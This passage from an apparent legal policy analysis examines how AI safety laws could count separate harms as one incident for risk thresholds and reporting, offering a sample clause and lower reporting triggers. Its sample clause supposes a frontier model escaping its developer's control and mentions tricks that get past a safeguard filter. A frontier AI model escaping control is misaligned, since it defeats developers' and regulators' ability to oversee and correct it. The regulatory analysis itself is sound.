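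Under US terrorism insurance law, the Treasury Secretary decides whether an attack counts as an act of terrorism for the program in which the government shares insurers' losses. An AI law could likewise let an official decide whether separate attacks count as a single incident. The official could use police and intelligence evidence that no developer has. Gomez and colleagues describe how intelligence work, journalism and independent audits exposed influence operations linked to Russian military intelligence. They conclude that even perfect data-sharing between AI developers would not have revealed the pattern.

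Which harms such a rule adds together, rightly or wrongly, depends on the official. The rule is also of little use to a developer that has to assess a model before release or report within 72 hours, because the official decides only afterward. The official might also avoid a finding that would embarrass the government or a favored company. Written criteria would reduce these problems, but choosing them raises the original drafting question again.

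The opposite approach is to omit the single-incident requirement, as in the Great American AI Act draft, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. Nobody would need to prove a plan or a common flaw, only that the model materially contributed to each harm in the total. But the total would include unconnected crimes, so it would depend heavily on the model's popularity and time on the market.

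Developers might find this rule the easiest to apply in advance, because they would not have to predict whether future attackers will know one another. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes a method that divides a risk into scenarios, separates the harm AI adds from the harm that would happen without it, and uses indicators such as benchmark scores to estimate the result.

The rule becomes much harder to follow after release, because the developer would have to track many small harms. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Those incidents were faults in the services themselves, and a developer's monitoring is even less likely to detect a theft from a stranger's bank account.

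### A sample clause

The following clause is an illustration, not wording from any law or bill. It combines a plan-based rule, two other ways of linking harms, and a time limit.

> (1) For risk assessment and reporting under this act, two or more events count as a single incident if they begin within the same 180-day period and result from:
>
> (a) one plan carried out by the same person or by people acting together;
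>
> (b) one escape of a frontier model from its developer's control; or
>
> (c) one specific safeguard flaw, counting only events after the developer knew or should have known of the flaw.
>
> (2) Use of the same model does not by itself connect events.
>
> (3) An event counts toward the total only if it involves or results from conduct listed in this act by one or more of the developer's frontier models.
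>
> (4) The developer first decides whether events are a single incident, based on the facts it knows or could reasonably discover. The agency may replace that decision with its own, in writing and with reasons, subject to court review. The reporting deadline then runs from the day the developer receives the agency's decision.
>
> (5) Connecting events does not reduce the reports or penalties due for any event that reaches the threshold alone.

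The plan in (1)(a) covers Cases A to C. Its main weakness is that a plan can be hard to prove, since a careful group can spread its work over many accounts and several companies' models. The escape in (1)(b) covers Case F, but only if the 4,001 thefts needed to pass $1 billion begin within 180 days, an average of about 22 a day.

Clause (1)(c), which links harms through one flaw, covers only one version of Case D. The developer's knowledge matters under this clause because a company that leaves a known flaw open has a fair chance to prevent the later thefts. "One flaw" is hard to define. Two tricks that get past the same filter could count as one flaw or two, and a developer would have a reason to say two. The clause does not cover the openly released copy whose safeguards a stranger removed, unless the stranger exploited a specific flaw that the developer should have known about.

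The 180-day limit is based on the EU rules and is somewhat arbitrary. To reach the threshold in Case B, the group has to hit 1,667 firms within 180 days, or just over nine a day. A group that hit eight firms a day would do about $1.75 billion of damage in a year but never reach the threshold, because it would do only $864 million in any 180 days. A one-year limit would cover that group, but it would also cover more loosely connected attacks and require developers to keep track of attacks for longer.

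Under paragraph (3), harm from a campaign's closely supervised cyberattacks does not count toward the total. The variation on Case A in which people direct 15 of the 40 attacks would therefore fall one death short of the threshold. The result is harsh, but it limits the total to harm from conduct on the list.

The developer decides first whether the attacks are connected, because it has the model's records and only days to report. It also has a reason to find no connection, so the agency can overrule it. The agency can do little about attacks it hasn't heard of, so it would still depend on victims, police and whistleblowers to report them. New York might be able to adopt part of such a clause without a new statute, since Future of Privacy Forum notes that the RAISE Act provides rulemaking authority. A regulation that treated six months of attacks as one incident could still be challenged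 for stretching the word "single".

Under paragraph (5), a developer that fails to report three attacks with 60 deaths each cannot use aggregation to count them as one violation. The clause applies only to assessment and reporting, so it also does not widen a liability shield like the one in Illinois's failed SB 3444.

Before release, a developer could apply the clause by estimating the most harm that one group, one escape or one unrepaired flaw could cause in 180 days. The estimates would be uncertain, but the developer would know what to estimate.

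### A lower trigger for reports

Legislators could instead leave the catastrophe definition unchanged and require developers to report related events earlier. For example, a developer might have to report once events connected under the sample clause had together caused at least five deaths or serious injuries, or at least $50 million in property damage. The table compares that trigger with a rule that adds the same events together but keeps the present threshold.

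| Case | Report due after, at the present threshold | Report due after, at the lower trigger |
|---|---|---|
| A | 26th hospital | 3rd hospital |
| B | 1,667th firm, in the fifth month | 84th firm, in the second week |
| C | 4th city | 1st city |
| D, with a known shared flaw | 251st theft | 13th theft |
| F | 4,001st theft | 200th theft |

The lower trigger would make little difference in Case A, because the attacks would be over before any report was due. In the other cases, it could give the authorities time to warn later victims. It would also make mistakes about whether harms are connected less serious, since a wrong guess would lead to one unnecessary report without labeling the model a catastrophic risk.

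Other laws already use low triggers. Under the EU AI Act, one death can be enough for a "serious incident". According to Sidhu and colleagues, the reporting deadlines are 10 days for a death, 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and 15 days for other cases. The definition was written for AI systems and fits the models behind them less well. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that relying only on the definition's wording could defeat the purpose of informing regulators about systemic risks.

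The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has alternatives to its $5,000 loss test, including physical injury to any person, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to ten or more computers within a year. An AI law could similarly require a report after attacks on ten victims, so the developer would not have to estimate each victim's losses.

The main objection is that an agency could receive more reports than it can read, because if a model has hundreds of millions of users, some of them will always be committing crimes with it. Requiring a common plan, escape or flaw would screen out many of these reports.

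For harm that never stops, Gomez and colleagues recommend a different trigger, based on how banks compare fraud losses with a normal level. A developer that usually detects 20 thefts a month would report a jump to 60, whether or not the thieves knew each other. This would cover the version of Case D that the sample clause leaves out, but it requires agreed categories of harm and enough past data to show what is normal. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that AI regulators have neither yet.

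A lower trigger would not make developers include small related attacks in their published frameworks or assessments of catastrophic risk. But it would help some whistleblowers in California and Illinois, because ignoring the trigger would violate the AI law, and covered employees could report that violation.
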